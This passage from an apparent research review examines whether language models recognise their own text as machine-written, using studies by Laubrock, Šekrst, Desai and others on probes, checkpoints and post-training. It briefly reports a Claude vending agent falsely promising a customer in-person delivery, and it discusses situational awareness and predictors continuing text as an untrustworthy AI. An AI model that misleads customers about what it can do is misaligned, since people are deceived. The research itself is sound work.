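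The influence of human selection on the subject matter probably did not stay constant across models. With GPT-4 base, janus often found all four continuations correct and insightful, and so was mostly choosing the direction of the text. With a weaker model, an operator uses many choices to avoid nonsense, so even if the total number of choices is the same, far more of them can go towards the subject matter with a stronger model. janus concedes that their preferences often lead towards self-description.

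Even a real increase might not come from a model noticing its own output. A better model needs fewer cues to recognise a genre, and a newer corpus may contain more discussion of language models. GPT-4 base also tended to place janus's writing on LessWrong, where people often discuss language models. A model that is good at identifying janus as the author should mention language models sooner for that reason alone.

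As the previous section noted, janus reports that self-description comes faster in coherent text. This is a problem for the genre explanation too. If models describe themselves because odd details suggest a story about an unreal world, they shouldn't do so faster in coherent text.

To settle the matter, researchers would need to run the uncurated sampling test proposed in the previous section on several generations of base models, using the same openings. Readers who don't know which model produced which text would then count remarks about unreal worlds separately from remarks about language models. Šekrst examined about 90,000 continuations from two families of models, which shows that counting on this scale is practical. Researchers would need roughly 1,100 continuations from each model to have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 2% from one of 4% at the usual 5% significance level. A Loom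 session of 80 continuations would be expected to contain about two mentions at the lower rate and three at the higher.

They would also need to know how often people mention simulation in the original human continuations of the same openings. A model that only imitates its training text should come close to that rate at temperature 1. If people mention simulation in 0.1% of continuations and the model does so in 2%, familiar stories can't be the whole explanation.

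Some of the evidence may already exist, because Loom-type tools can export a whole tree, including the branches the operator rejected. Anyone who still has an old session could publish it in full, then rerun the same prompt on the same model, choosing branches at random. The difference in how often simulation talk appears in the two sessions would measure how much of it came from the operator's choices.

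## The view that post-training, not pretraining, teaches a model that it is the writer

Whether a base model talks about simulation because of inference or imitation, it only read text during training and never wrote any. Asvin G. and Lindsey argue that never having written matters more than anything the model read, and that a model comes to recognise itself as the writer in post-training. Šekrst reaches a related conclusion from the philosophy of the word "I" and from counts of phrases in training text.

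### Why pretraining gives no feedback

Pretraining reduces a loss on documents that already exist:

loss = − Σ log P(token | all earlier tokens in the document)

During pretraining, the model's probabilities determine the loss but never the next token, so anticipating the effects of its outputs does not reduce the loss. Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that the model has no incentive to recognise its own writing either.

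In reinforcement learning, the model writes the whole answer and is scored on the result. As an invented example, if an answer is 200 tokens long and each token has a 0.5% chance of ruining it, only 37% of answers will be free of such errors. If the model becomes more confident and cuts the chance to 0.1%, 82% will be. The same change would not improve predictions of human text, because if people make such errors on 0.5% of tokens, then 0.5% is the right prediction. Extra confidence therefore helps a model only on text it is writing itself.

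Asvin G. and Lindsey call the change that post-training makes a shift from simulation to enaction. A simulating model predicts a character from the outside, while an enacting model treats its own internal states as determining what the character will say. This shift should lower entropy, and they report such a drop in post-trained models but almost none in base models.

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) made an earlier version of the argument in *Predictive Minds*. They drew on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which a brain predicts its sensory input and also acts to make those predictions come true. They think language models fit the theory, except that the models barely perceive the results of their actions. They illustrate this with a person whose only input is footage from dozens of security cameras, and who has to work out which figure on the screens is them. Knowing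 their own hair colour would help, but waving a hand would work much better. Papers about language models give a base model information something like the hair colour, but during pretraining the model can't act and observe the result, as the person does by waving.

A base model could in principle test whether it is the writer while generating, because each token it produces enters its context. Kulveit and colleagues count learning within the context as a minimal form of the missing feedback loop between acting and perceiving the results. The model would put almost all the probability on a word that a person would be unlikely to use, then check whether the word appears. If the model gives the word 99%, and a person would have used it there once in 10,000 times, its appearance adds 9.2 nats of evidence that the model is the writer. But a well-calibrated base model imitates people, so it also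 gives the word a chance of one in 10,000, and the word's appearance is no evidence. Post-training can make the test work by making the model's predictions differ from people's.

### How fine-tuning singles out one speaker

When a base model trains on a published interview, the journalist's questions count towards the loss as much as the answers. Supervised fine-tuning typically uses the same loss but counts only the tokens in the assistant's turns. The model still reads the user's lines, but it is trained only to predict the assistant's. Asvin G. and Lindsey describe this as breaking the symmetry between the Assistant and every other character. Developers also choose the assistant's lines for reasons besides how likely people are to write them, such as whether an answer is correct.

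The training text also changes. Šekrst found that the phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile, a pretraining corpus from 2020, but occurs about 2,700 times per billion tokens in a set of fine-tuning dialogues. Šekrst writes that pretraining text carries "depictions of machines that speak", while post-training text carries "a machine speaking". Šekrst had expected a newer pretraining corpus, which includes chatbot transcripts, to make a base model use such phrases by default, but it didn't, and the model rarely spoke as a chatbot outside stories about chatbots.

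*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) tested which speaker a post-trained model treats as itself. G. had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct summarise news articles in the voices of various characters, then asked the same model, with no character assigned, whether it had written each summary. The average probability it gave was 89% for the librarian's summaries and 5% for the pirate's, although it had written both. It was about as likely to claim summaries by its own base model as those it had written as the Assistant. G. therefore describes the model's self-recognition as recognition of the Assistant.

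G. also asked the model to judge authorship while playing a character. When the character was distinctive, such as a dragon, the best predictor of its claims of authorship was how much more confidently the model read the text as that character than as the Assistant. G. interprets this as a rough version of the odds calculation for machine authorship, with the Assistant as the rival author. The evidence is correlational, but for seven of the eight most distinctive characters, the Assistant was among the best three of 23 candidate rivals.

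### The reference condition

A model can write "I am a language model" without the sentence being about itself. Under Šekrst's reference condition, a first-person report is about the system producing it only if its "I" refers to that system.

The idea goes back to the philosopher John Perry, who described following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper whose torn sack was making a mess. He already believed that this shopper was making a mess, but he could not think "I am making a mess" and do something about the sack until he realised that he was the shopper. The amnesiac Brad Pitt in Berglund and colleagues' example lacks the same kind of knowledge.

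Suppose a base model continues a story in which a chatbot says, "I am a language model trained to predict text." The sentence is true of the network, but "I" refers to the chatbot in the story. In the next document, the same network will just as readily write "I am a retired teacher." Šekrst compares this with an actor who says she is Danish in *Hamlet* and denies it offstage. The actor speaks for herself when she denies it, but a language model has no equivalent of being offstage, because everything it writes continues some context.

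Šekrst's test is whether a system describes itself the same way across frames, including frames that presuppose the opposite answer. Consistent answers aren't enough by themselves, because developers could train the same answer into every frame. The test also concerns what a model says about itself, so a model could fail it and still use an inference about who wrote its context.

The condition doesn't clearly favour post-training either. Šekrst concludes that base models fail it, but leaves open whether the "I" of a chat model refers to the deployed system. Marks and colleagues give examples in which it seems not to. In one, a Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. They attribute this to the underlying model still predicting what a character would say, even after post-training. If so, post-training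 teaches a model which character to write, which is not the same as teaching it that it is the writer.

### Whether feedback is what matters

One objection comes from Asvin G. and Lindsey's own results. In a model with a published checkpoint from each stage of post-training, the drop in entropy on its own text first appeared after supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning is next-token prediction on fixed dialogues, so it gives the model no more feedback than pretraining. Preference optimisation on answers prepared in advance then extended the effect beyond the assistant's turn. Training on a single speaker's lines, or selecting those lines for quality, is therefore a more plausible cause than feedback.

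Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that this may happen because fine-tuning makes the model more confident in the assistant's turns, so its own tokens there surprise it less. Unsurprising tokens then make the next predictions more confident, as they do in base models. If this were the full explanation, the drop in entropy would not show that a model represents itself as the writer, just as confidence on a memorised poem does not. However, G. found that the post-trained model almost never claimed to have written memorised passages, even though it read them with very low entropy, so its explicit claims must depend on more than low entropy.

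### Inferring a machine author without an "I"

A base model can infer that a language model wrote its context without inferring that it is the writer. Astral Codex Ten reported that GPT-3 fell into a loop and ended it with a third-person remark that the text was an example of a transformer language model's output.

Post-training may not help with this inference. Laubrock, whose base models encoded authorship without using it in their answers, found that post-training made the answers less accurate on average. In a pilot test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 judged short German chat messages, including some they had written in imitation of students. They called at most 7% and 14% of their own messages AI-written, respectively. The test was hard because the messages were meant to pass as human, but it shows that a chat model can fail to recognize its own writing as AI-written.

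This objection refutes the claim that base models infer nothing about who wrote their context, but not the narrower claims that they don't recognise their own output and that their "I" doesn't refer to them. Inferring that an AI wrote the text, even without identifying itself as that AI, is enough for a model to have the safety problem that Hubinger and colleagues describe, in which a predictor continues a text as an untrustworthy AI would.

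### Whether pretraining could be enough

The no-feedback argument fits a corpus of human writing best, but current corpora also contain text from language models. A model that can recognise such text will predict it better. Berglund and colleagues suggest that text by similar models may be especially easy to predict, because the model can use a form of introspection instead of simulating a different writer. The benefit may be small. If one document in a thousand is by a machine, and recognising it lowers the loss by 0.05 nats per token, the average loss over the whole corpus falls by 0.00005 nats per token. But models do learn facts that matter in far fewer documents than that. The text always comes from another model, usually an older one, so training on it rewards a model more for recognising language models in general than for recognising itself.

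Berglund and colleagues left open whether situational awareness could emerge entirely in pretraining, even if it didn't improve prediction. A model with an accurate enough picture of the world would represent earlier language models, the companies that built them and the hardware they run on. At some point, it might be simpler for that picture to include the fact that the model is itself a language model. For example, this would help explain why most of what it processes comes from American online sources of the 2020s, a tiny fraction of the places and times in which people have used language.

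They call this discussion speculative, and their experiments didn't test it directly, since they fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots. The no-feedback argument doesn't rule it out, because a model can learn something that its training doesn't specifically reward. Šekrst's results don't rule it out either. The base models in that study showed no growth in self-description over most of pretraining, but they had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and janus's claim is about much larger models.

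### What each view predicts

Unless the table says otherwise, its predictions are about base models. Where the views predict the same result, the test can't decide between them.

| Test | Capable base models notice | Familiar stories and human selection | Post-training teaches it | Where they predict the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling machine text from human text | Activations separate the two, and the model's continuations change as a result | Activations may separate them, because the styles differ | Activations may separate them, because this needs no "I" | **All three** are compatible with a successful probe |
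| Answering who is writing | With enough of its own text in context and no mention of AI, a large model names a language model | The model names whatever author the frame suggests, usually a person | The model follows the frame, while a chat model says it is an AI | **Stories and post-training** agree on base models; **all three** expect a chat model to say it is an AI |
| Recognising own output | Possible in large models, but noticing a machine author doesn't require it | Nothing beyond the effect of low surprise | Absent in base models, appears with fine-tuning | **All three** are compatible with finding none in base models |
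| Growth with size | Suspicion of a machine author rises with size, even in uncurated text | Simulation talk may rise as models recognise genres better, up to its rate in comparable human text | Little growth in base models, more after post-training | **Noticing and stories** both allow more simulation talk in larger models |
| Sensitivity to cues | Cues strengthen the effect, but some of it remains without them | Cues produce most of the effect | Base models follow the frame; in chat models, the markers of the assistant's turn matter most | **All three** expect cues to matter, so only what remains without them can count |

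## Whether base models can tell machine text from human text

A base model can infer that a machine wrote its context only if the text contains evidence of this and the model detects that evidence. Laubrock tested both conditions on six small open-weight base models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions. The base models were Gemma 3 in two sizes, Qwen3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5.

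### The texts and the three measurements

The texts are all in German and come from three collections. The first consists of short chat messages that students wrote for a psychology course and never published. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote messages on the same topics, some from a plain prompt asking for a natural group-chat message. For others, the models imitated a student's other messages, then revised the result to fix whatever students said still sounded like AI. Laubrock cut every message to its first 25 words, which left 61 human and 239 AI messages.

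The second collection starts from 14 local newspaper articles that were apparently never available digitally. One model listed each article's topic and key facts, and GPT-5.4 wrote new articles of the same length from that list, sometimes imitating the journalist's style. This gave 38 human and 65 AI segments. The third collection pairs 119 chapter summaries printed in German textbooks with 119 summaries by ChatGPT 5.3.

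Laubrock then scored every text in three ways. The first score came from a probe of the model's activations, and the second from a word n-gram classifier that used only the frequencies of single words and word pairs. The third was how strongly the model's own answer leaned towards "AI". Laubrock tested the probes and classifiers only on texts whose human source was not in their training data, so they couldn't succeed by recognising a topic.

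To compare the scores, he used a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d prime"). Suppose someone draws one AI text and one human text at random. The probability that the AI text gets the higher "AI" score is the AUC, and

d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

where z converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Guessing gives an AUC of 50% and a d′ of 0. A d′ of 1 means the AI text scores higher 76% of the time, and a d′ of 2 means 92%. When d′ is negative, the AI text usually gets the *lower* score. At −1, it scores higher only 24% of the time.

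d′ depends only on the order of the scores. A model that answers "human" to every text can still have a high d′ if it is a little less sure about the AI texts. A general bias towards "human" can't make d′ negative, because it lowers every score equally. For d′ to be negative, features that are more common in the AI texts must push the answer towards "human".

The table shows median values of d′. The probe medians cover base and post-trained models together, and each answer median covers six models.

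| Texts | Probes | Word n-grams | Base models' answers | Post-trained models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | 1.73 | −0.22 | −0.71 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | near maximum (AUC at least 99%) | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | near maximum (AUC at least 99%) | 0.22 | −0.03 |

Probes separated machine text from human text well, but the models' answers mostly failed to. On the chat messages, the answers of all six base models had a negative d′. The highest d′ for a base model's answers was 1.64, for the larger Gemma 3 on the textbook summaries, so a base model's answers can sometimes reflect the distinction it encodes.

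### Why word counts matter

The probe results don't establish that the base models recognize machine-written text without reporting it, because word n-grams did at least as well as the probes. A probe on the average of the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the network processes them, reached 1.48 on the chat messages. Any language model has to encode which words a text contains, so a probe can succeed without the model having a concept of machine authorship.

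A concept of machine authorship should carry over from one kind of text to another. When Laubrock trained probes on the newspaper segments and applied them to the chat messages, they tended to rate the human messages as more machine-like than the AI ones, with a median d′ of about −0.5 in the Gemma 3 models and Qwen3. Probes trained on the chat messages transferred weakly to the newspaper segments, with median d′ between 0.37 and 0.87. In a later test, n-gram classifiers trained on news also reversed the chat messages, so the reversal comes from the texts, because some features that mark AI writing in news articles mark human writing in group chats.

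The models may still have a general representation of machine authorship. A probe finds whatever best separates its training texts, so if word choice separates them easily, the probe may miss a weaker signal that holds across genres. A stronger test would train probes and word-count classifiers on many genres and many generating models, then compare them on a genre left out of training.

The word counts show that the text contains evidence of machine authorship. If the classifier's scores follow two normal curves of equal width, the average evidence in an AI text is d′²/2, or about 1.5 nats for a d′ of 1.73. Each text was 25 words that a model wrote to pass as a student's. At the same rate, about 77 words would take a reader from a 1% prior on machine authorship to even odds. This is a rough estimate, and the classifier had labelled examples of this kind of text, which a base model doesn't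 have.

### What post-training changes

Laubrock gave each base model and its post-trained version identical prompts. The post-trained version was less sensitive in 14 of 18 comparisons, and the average change in d′ was −0.34, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.56 to −0.11. Average sensitivity fell in all six model families, though only slightly in OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. With two more prompt wordings included, the average change was −0.29. Individual results varied a lot with the wording, so the decline doesn't hold for every model and text type.

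Most of the drop happened during supervised fine-tuning. On the textbook summaries, the figure for Apertus fell from 0.43 to −0.04 at that stage, then stayed near zero through reinforcement learning and preference optimisation. The figure for OLMo 2 fell from −0.12 to −0.50 and then hardly changed.

Fine-tuning mostly changed how the models answer the question, and changed their encoding of the text much less. A probe trained on a base model's activations over the text worked almost as well on the post-trained model. Laubrock also swapped activations between the base and fine-tuned versions of Apertus and OLMo 2 halfway through the network. Swapping the activations over the text did not affect the answers, while swapping those over the question and answer cue transferred the whole difference between the two versions' answers. In the lower layers of Apertus, however, the text activations accounted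 for part of that difference.

A likely reason is that fine-tuning never taught the models to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 and a sample of Apertus's for requests to make this judgment and found none, but he found thousands of requests to judge whether a statement is true. On that task, fine-tuning helped where the base model had misread the question. For negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", it raised Apertus's d′ from −0.88 to 4.54, the highest possible value in that test.

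On the chat messages, most of the post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI writing, but the human messages in this collection had more adjectives and long words. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated picture of AI writing as formal and impersonal, though he couldn't test this directly.

### Two thousand labelled examples

To test whether training data can set the direction of the answers, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and 1,994 judgments of German news texts with correct labels. A control version used random labels.

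After training with correct labels, d′ was 4.28 on held-out news texts, against 0.13 for the control trained with random labels. It also rose on texts by other models, to 2.18 on the newspaper segments and 1.39 on the textbook summaries, where the control stayed near zero. The model had learned a rule for news that gives the wrong answer for group chats, and d′ on the chat messages fell to −0.58, against −0.21 for the control. A probe could still separate the chat messages after this training, with a d′ of 1.32.

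This experiment also gives the best evidence that base models encode more than word frequencies. Laubrock trained a probe on the base model's activations for news and used it to score the chat messages. Message by message, the probe's scores correlated at 0.68 with the fine-tuned model's answers. A word-count classifier trained on the same news reached only 0.32, and controlling for its scores barely reduced the probe's correlation. So the fine-tuned model was using something in the base model's activations that word counts miss, though it could be style rather than authorship.

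Examples in the prompt helped too. Putting 16 labelled messages before each chat message raised the smaller Gemma 3 base model's score from −0.21 to 0.48. Two examples hardly made a difference.

### What the study leaves open about base models

Laubrock's prompts stated in advance that either a person or an AI had written the text, so the activations he probed came from models that had already read the two possible answers. janus claims that base models notice machine text without being told. Testing this would require running the probes on the same texts without the introduction.

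Direct questions are also a poor fit for base models. Before fine-tuning, OLMo 2 labeled 89% of the chat messages as AI-written when the question listed the options in one order, and none in the other order. Averaging over both orders removes some of this noise. Laubrock also didn't measure whether the models continue machine text differently from human text, which is the most important evidence for the view that they notice the difference.

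The German texts may have made the task harder for models that saw mostly English in training, and Laubrock didn't repeat the authorship test in English. He also notes that larger models might not score below chance, and janus's reports concern models many times larger than these.

A more basic difficulty is that chat models wrote all the machine texts. A base model that generates text reads base-model output, which may look much more human. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave models the first 500 words of various British English texts and compared their continuations with the originals. They scored each text on six dimensions of style, such as how narrative it is, computed from 67 grammatical features. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human authors overall. It differed from them on average about as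 much as the first and second halves of the same human text differ from each other. Most chat models wrote denser, more informational prose than the humans did.

If base-model text is this close to human text in style, it would probably be much harder to detect with Laubrock's probes and word counts. But grammatical features can't capture the clues that janus describes, such as a contradiction or a mobile phone in a Victorian story. Milička and colleagues also found no systematic difference in style between temperatures 0 and 1. This is consistent with the earlier calculation that low-temperature text is detectable, because that calculation relies on how predictable each token is, which the style dimensions don't measure.

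### Why current chat models seem to do both badly and well

In Laubrock's pilot, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 rarely recognised their own chat messages as AI-written. But Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* that the best chat models now match specialised detectors. They gave each model one document, without tools or reference texts, and asked it to list its evidence and then judge whether a person or an AI wrote the prose. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts.

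This study also tested the two models from the pilot. GPT-5.4 judged the prose correctly in 81.0% of 860 documents, and Opus 4.6 in 84.4%. AI had written or edited the prose in about two thirds of those documents. In the pilot, GPT-5.4 recognised at most 7% of its own messages. If it had recognised the AI prose here at that rate, it would have scored at most 37%, even with every human text right. Since the models were the same, the difference between the two studies' results must come mainly from the texts or the way the researchers asked.

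The wording of the prompt probably has little effect on accuracy. When Desai and colleagues tried four prompts on GPT-6.1 Sol, ranging from a bare question to their full prompt, its accuracy on prose rose only from 88.3% to 89.8%.

Length probably explains much of the difference. The documents in their full collection averaged 751 words, while the pilot used messages of a few short sentences. At the rate estimated above, 25 words contain about 1.5 nats of evidence and 751 words would contain about 45. Even a third of that would easily outweigh a 1% prior. The chat messages were also in German, and many imitated a particular student.

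With so little evidence, answering "human" nearly every time can be reasonable. An ideal judge that had only the evidence in the word counts and believed that AI writes 2% of messages in private group chats would call only about 8% of the AI messages AI. The pilot's confidence ratings support a low prior as the explanation for the larger models' answers. Ranked by confidence, Opus 4.6's judgments had an AUC of 69% to 90%, depending on the prompt, so even when it called AI messages human, it was often less sure of them than of the human messages. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini ranked the messages worse than chance, which a low prior can't explain.

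More capable models also tend to do better. On the same 860 documents, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, from 2024, judged 30.5% of the prose correctly, slightly worse than always answering "human". Across 61 models, the correlation between general capability and accuracy on prose and ideas together was 0.94. Desai and colleagues suggest that training on web text that includes a lot of machine writing helps, and cite an estimate that AI wrote 31% of the good-quality web text from August 2026.

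These results limit how far Laubrock's finding about post-training extends, because every model that Desai and colleagues tested on this task is post-trained, and the best are excellent at it. The results don't show whether the underlying base models could do the same, and the companies that make the best models keep their base versions private.

The models could also identify which company's model had written a text. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the right company for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. Identifying the exact model was much harder. Claude Fable 5.2 did so for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, and it usually named an older model from the same company. A model can therefore be almost certain that some Claude model wrote a text without identifying which one, so this certainty doesn't show that it recognises its own output.

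Fable 5.2 also named the reviewer behind 55% of about 15,000 anonymous conference reviews that had never been public. It did best with people whose writing it had probably seen often in training. This makes it more believable that GPT-4 base could name who wrote forum comments, as janus reported, and it shows that a capable model can infer a lot about an author from a single text.

Dates in a text could affect these judgments by changing the prior probability that a machine wrote it. Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it mentioned a date before language models were common. But when Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, the strongest models changed at most four of their verdicts on the prose, as few as when the same prompt was run again. In long documents, the evidence in the writing seems to outweigh the prior. The prior should matter much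 more when a base model is only a few dozen words into its own text. GPT-4 base usually dated texts to 2020 or 2021, so it would have had little reason to infer that a machine wrote them.

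## What base models say when asked who is writing

Laubrock had base models choose between two possible authors for a finished text. Researchers can also ask a base model about itself and see what kind of speaker it answers as. Šekrst collected about 85,000 such answers from small base models at many points in pretraining.

### Forty items, repeated throughout pretraining

Šekrst used two families of models whose developers publish checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at different points in training. Pythia was trained on the Pile, and OLMo 2 on the newer corpus, which includes some chatbot transcripts. She ran 34 checkpoints of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters and 32 of an OLMo 2 model with about a billion. She also ran two checkpoints of a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters to see whether model size made a difference.

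She finalized the forty test items after a pilot. Some compare the probabilities of single next words, some compare whole sentences, and eight are chat prompts used only with post-trained versions. The items most relevant to authorship put each of ten statements, such as "I am conscious" and "I am made of parameters", in all five frames. With 25 samples per combination, each checkpoint wrote 1,250 continuations of up to 60 tokens at temperature 0.8.

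The chatbot story, the third-person report and the negated frame all mention a machine before the model generates any text. The negated frame opens with a statement that the model has no inner life. The other two of the five frames, the bare question and the quotation, do not specify who is speaking.

Šekrst then searched the continuations for first-person AI statements, such as "I am an AI" or "I'm a language model", and third-person references, such as "the chatbot replied".

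### Chatbots in stories, people elsewhere

The smaller Pythia model made a first-person AI statement in 62 of 42,500 continuations, or 0.15%. Šekrst read all 62 and judged every one accidental. The model wrote lines for human speakers, such as someone discussing meditation or an interviewee answering a reporter.

The OLMo 2 base model did so in 765 of 40,000 continuations, or 1.9%. It made no such statements at the start of training or after a billion tokens, but was making them by 147 billion. From then until four trillion tokens, the count stayed between 6 and 45 per 1,250 continuations without rising further. The story frame accounted for 74% of the statements, which appeared in about 7% of its continuations. The rate for bare questions was 0.8%.

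These counts miss many lines that a machine speaks. In the story frame the speaker is always a chatbot, yet in about 93% of the continuations it doesn't say that it is one. A chatbot that answers "Yes, I am" has no reason to add that it is a language model. For the same reason, a plain "No" to a bare question doesn't reveal whether the model was writing as a person or as a machine.

Šekrst compares writing as a machine with writing about machines by dividing the number of continuations with a first-person AI statement by the number with a third-person reference. Third-person references appeared in 29% of the OLMo base continuations, and the ratio was 0.065, or about fifteen continuations with a third-person reference for each one with a first-person statement. The table also includes the post-trained versions of OLMo 2, with and without the markers for user and assistant turns.

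| Model and format | First-person AI statements | First-person divided by third-person |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M, all checkpoints | 0.15% | 0.008 |
| OLMo 2 base, all checkpoints | 1.9% | 0.065 |
| OLMo 2 base, after four trillion tokens | 1.8% | 0.058 |
| OLMo 2 after supervised fine-tuning, with turn markers | 31.1% | 2.34 |
| OLMo 2 after supervised fine-tuning, plain text | 7.1% | 0.28 |
| OLMo 2 released assistant, with turn markers | 33.8% | 1.95 |
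| OLMo 2 released assistant, plain text | 5.2% | 0.17 |

The ratio of first-person statements to third-person references rose about thirtyfold between the base model and the released assistant, mostly because first-person statements became about 19 times as common. Third-person references fell by a little under half.

The ratios for base models are low largely because three of the frames mention a machine, which makes the continuations more likely to mention machines too. The Pythia figures imply that about 18% of its continuations contain third-person references, even though its corpus had very little text about chatbots. The same model would have had a different ratio with a different set of frames.

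The gap between Pythia and OLMo also cannot show how much the newer corpus matters. Šekrst counted phrases such as "asked the chatbot" 1,415 times in an index that stands in for OLMo's corpus and 138 times in the Pile. The index is almost seven times as large as the Pile, so the phrases were only about one and a half times as common per token. OLMo is also more than twice the size of the smaller Pythia and was trained on roughly ten times as much text. Any of these differences could have contributed to OLMo's higher rate of first-person AI statements.

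The answers about inner life also varied with the prompt's framing. After four trillion tokens of training, a classifier labeled 54% of the OLMo base model's story continuations as denials of the statement, compared with 41% of its answers to bare questions and 10% of its quotation continuations. The classifier counts any continuation containing words like "no" or "I don't" as a denial, so the percentages mean little on their own, and Šekrst uses them only for comparison.

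The negated frame consists of an opening statement followed by the bare frame's question. Adding the statement raised denials by 12 percentage points in the base model and 33 points in the released assistant. By this measure, post-training made the answers more dependent on what the prompt presupposed.

### The frame that asks about a source

The quotation frame is the only one that prompts the model to name the source of a piece of text, so it is the closest the study comes to asking about authorship. The prompt is a sentence such as "I am conscious" followed by "was generated by", and a natural continuation names a person, a program or a book. The smaller Pythia model used phrases like "as an AI" only six times, all in this frame.

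Šekrst studies what models say about their inner lives, so she classified the continuations by whether they affirmed or denied the quoted statement. These categories don't fit the quotation frame. At four trillion tokens, 197 of the OLMo model's 250 quotation continuations fell outside them. She doesn't report how many named a machine, but she has released all the continuations, so anyone could count.

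The ten statements would make that count more informative. A model that guesses the source of a sentence from its content should name a machine more often for "I am made of parameters" than for "I am in pain right now". People usually say that someone wrote or said a sentence, so the word "generated" favours a machine, but it does so equally for both statements.

Even so, the count would not measure whether the model notices its own writing, because a person wrote the quoted sentence. A model that attributed it to a machine would be wrong.

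The other frames have the same limitation. When the question comes up, the model has generated nothing, and its context contains only a line or so that Šekrst wrote. The model then adds at most 60 tokens. In the three-token example from the first section, sampling at temperature 0.8 gives about 0.009 nats of evidence per token. At that rate, 60 tokens would add about 0.5 nats and raise a 1% prior on machine authorship to less than 2%. These models' failure to identify themselves as machines is therefore no evidence against janus's claim, which is about models that have already written a lot of text.

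Researchers could still adapt the quotation frame to the test of uncurated samples proposed earlier. They would append "The text above was written by" to several hundred tokens of the model's own writing and to human writing on the same subject, then compare how much probability the model assigns to a machine author in each case.

### A phrase that four trillion tokens did not install

For one item, Šekrst compared the probabilities of six candidate words, including "feelings" and "access", as the next word after "As an AI language model, I don't have". She expected the newer corpus to teach OLMo to speak as a chatbot, which would have made "feelings" more likely during pretraining.

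From the first billion tokens to the end of pretraining, "feelings" had between 0.06% and 2% of the probability shared among the six words. "Access" reached about 95% by 147 billion tokens and mostly stayed near there. Supervised fine-tuning then raised "feelings" almost 200-fold, to 25%, in a single stage.

Counts of the phrase "as an AI language model" help explain the jump. It occurs 742 times in the corpus used as a stand-in for OLMo's pretraining data and 1,737 times in the fine-tuning dialogues, which are about 4,000 times smaller. The phrase therefore probably appeared more often in OLMo's fine-tuning than in all of its pretraining, and in fine-tuning it was in the lines the model was trained to produce.

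The flat curve is weaker evidence about what the base model knows than it looks. The prompt already identifies the speaker as an AI language model, so the item tests which word usually follows, not whether the model can infer the author. "Access" is also a reasonable answer for a chatbot. In the fine-tuning dialogues, "I don't have access" occurs about four times as often as "I don't have feelings", so a model that knew exactly how chatbots talk could still have preferred "access" throughout.

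The count of first-person AI statements, which stayed flat over the same period, is more relevant. Šekrst argues that if the base model failed to describe itself only because it lacked the ability, it should have gotten better at this as its other abilities improved. That argument is fair for training a small model longer, but not for GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times as large as any model she tested.

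### What a human "I" shows

The post-trained versions of OLMo 2 are a useful check on how to interpret base models, because they certainly learned to call themselves an AI. Šekrst reran them without the turn markers, on the same plain text as the base model. The share of the released assistant's continuations that contained a first-person AI statement fell from 33.8% to 5.2%. Denials in the negated frame fell from 92% to 49%, slightly below the base model's 54%.

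Some of the drop may occur because plain text is unusual input for a model trained on marked turns. But the assistant's statements about being an AI were still about three times as common as the base model's. Fine-tuning had taught the model to describe itself as an AI, and the turn markers largely controlled when it did.

The assistant sometimes wrote as a person even with the markers in place. When Šekrst asked whether it was conscious, it said no in 23 of 25 answers, with the standard statement that it was an AI language model. When she asked it to write a diary entry as itself, 24 of 25 entries described a human day, with activities such as walking by a river or jogging through a park.

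A model can have learned that it is an AI and still write "I" as someone who goes jogging, because diaries are written that way. A human-sounding answer is therefore weak evidence of what a model has failed to infer.

Šekrst also compared the probabilities of whole sentences in plain text. After four trillion tokens of training, the OLMo base model gave sentences like "I feel anxious today" a higher average log-probability than matched sentences like "I run on GPUs today", by 1.11 nats per token. In the released assistant, the difference was still 0.87. The machine sentences contain rarer words, which explains some of the difference in both models, but outside the chat format, "I" still seems to refer to a human by default after post-training.

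### Tests of larger base models

In December 2022, Perez and colleagues published tests that asked larger models about their own architecture and training. Ngo and colleagues call the results inconclusive, and report that a March 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 85% of the questions correctly with no examples in the prompt. That version was a chat model, so its score doesn't separate what it learned in pretraining from what it learned in post-training. A question about the model's architecture also presupposes that a machine is answering, so the model only has to supply the details.

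*The Assistant Axis* (2026) examines two larger base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, with prompts that leave the speaker open, such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". The experiment also used steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations while it generates text. For each base model, the vector was the difference between the post-trained version's average activations when it answered as its usual Assistant and when it played other roles.

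When steered along this direction, the base models tended to write as helpful people. With more steering, both models described more supportive and professional jobs, such as therapist and consultant, and fewer religious callings. If they already connected the direction with being an AI, steering should have made them describe themselves as AIs. *The Assistant Axis* suggests that the Assistant develops from helpful human characters that a base model already represents, and that post-training adds the link to being an AI.

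This agrees with Šekrst's results, in models up to about 50 times the size of her largest. But people use these openings to write about themselves, and a base model could represent an AI speaker along some other direction. The completions ran to 512 tokens, long enough for a model to start detecting its own text. But the labels covered only the speaker's purpose and the first three traits in each completion, so they would probably have missed a remark near the end about being a language model.

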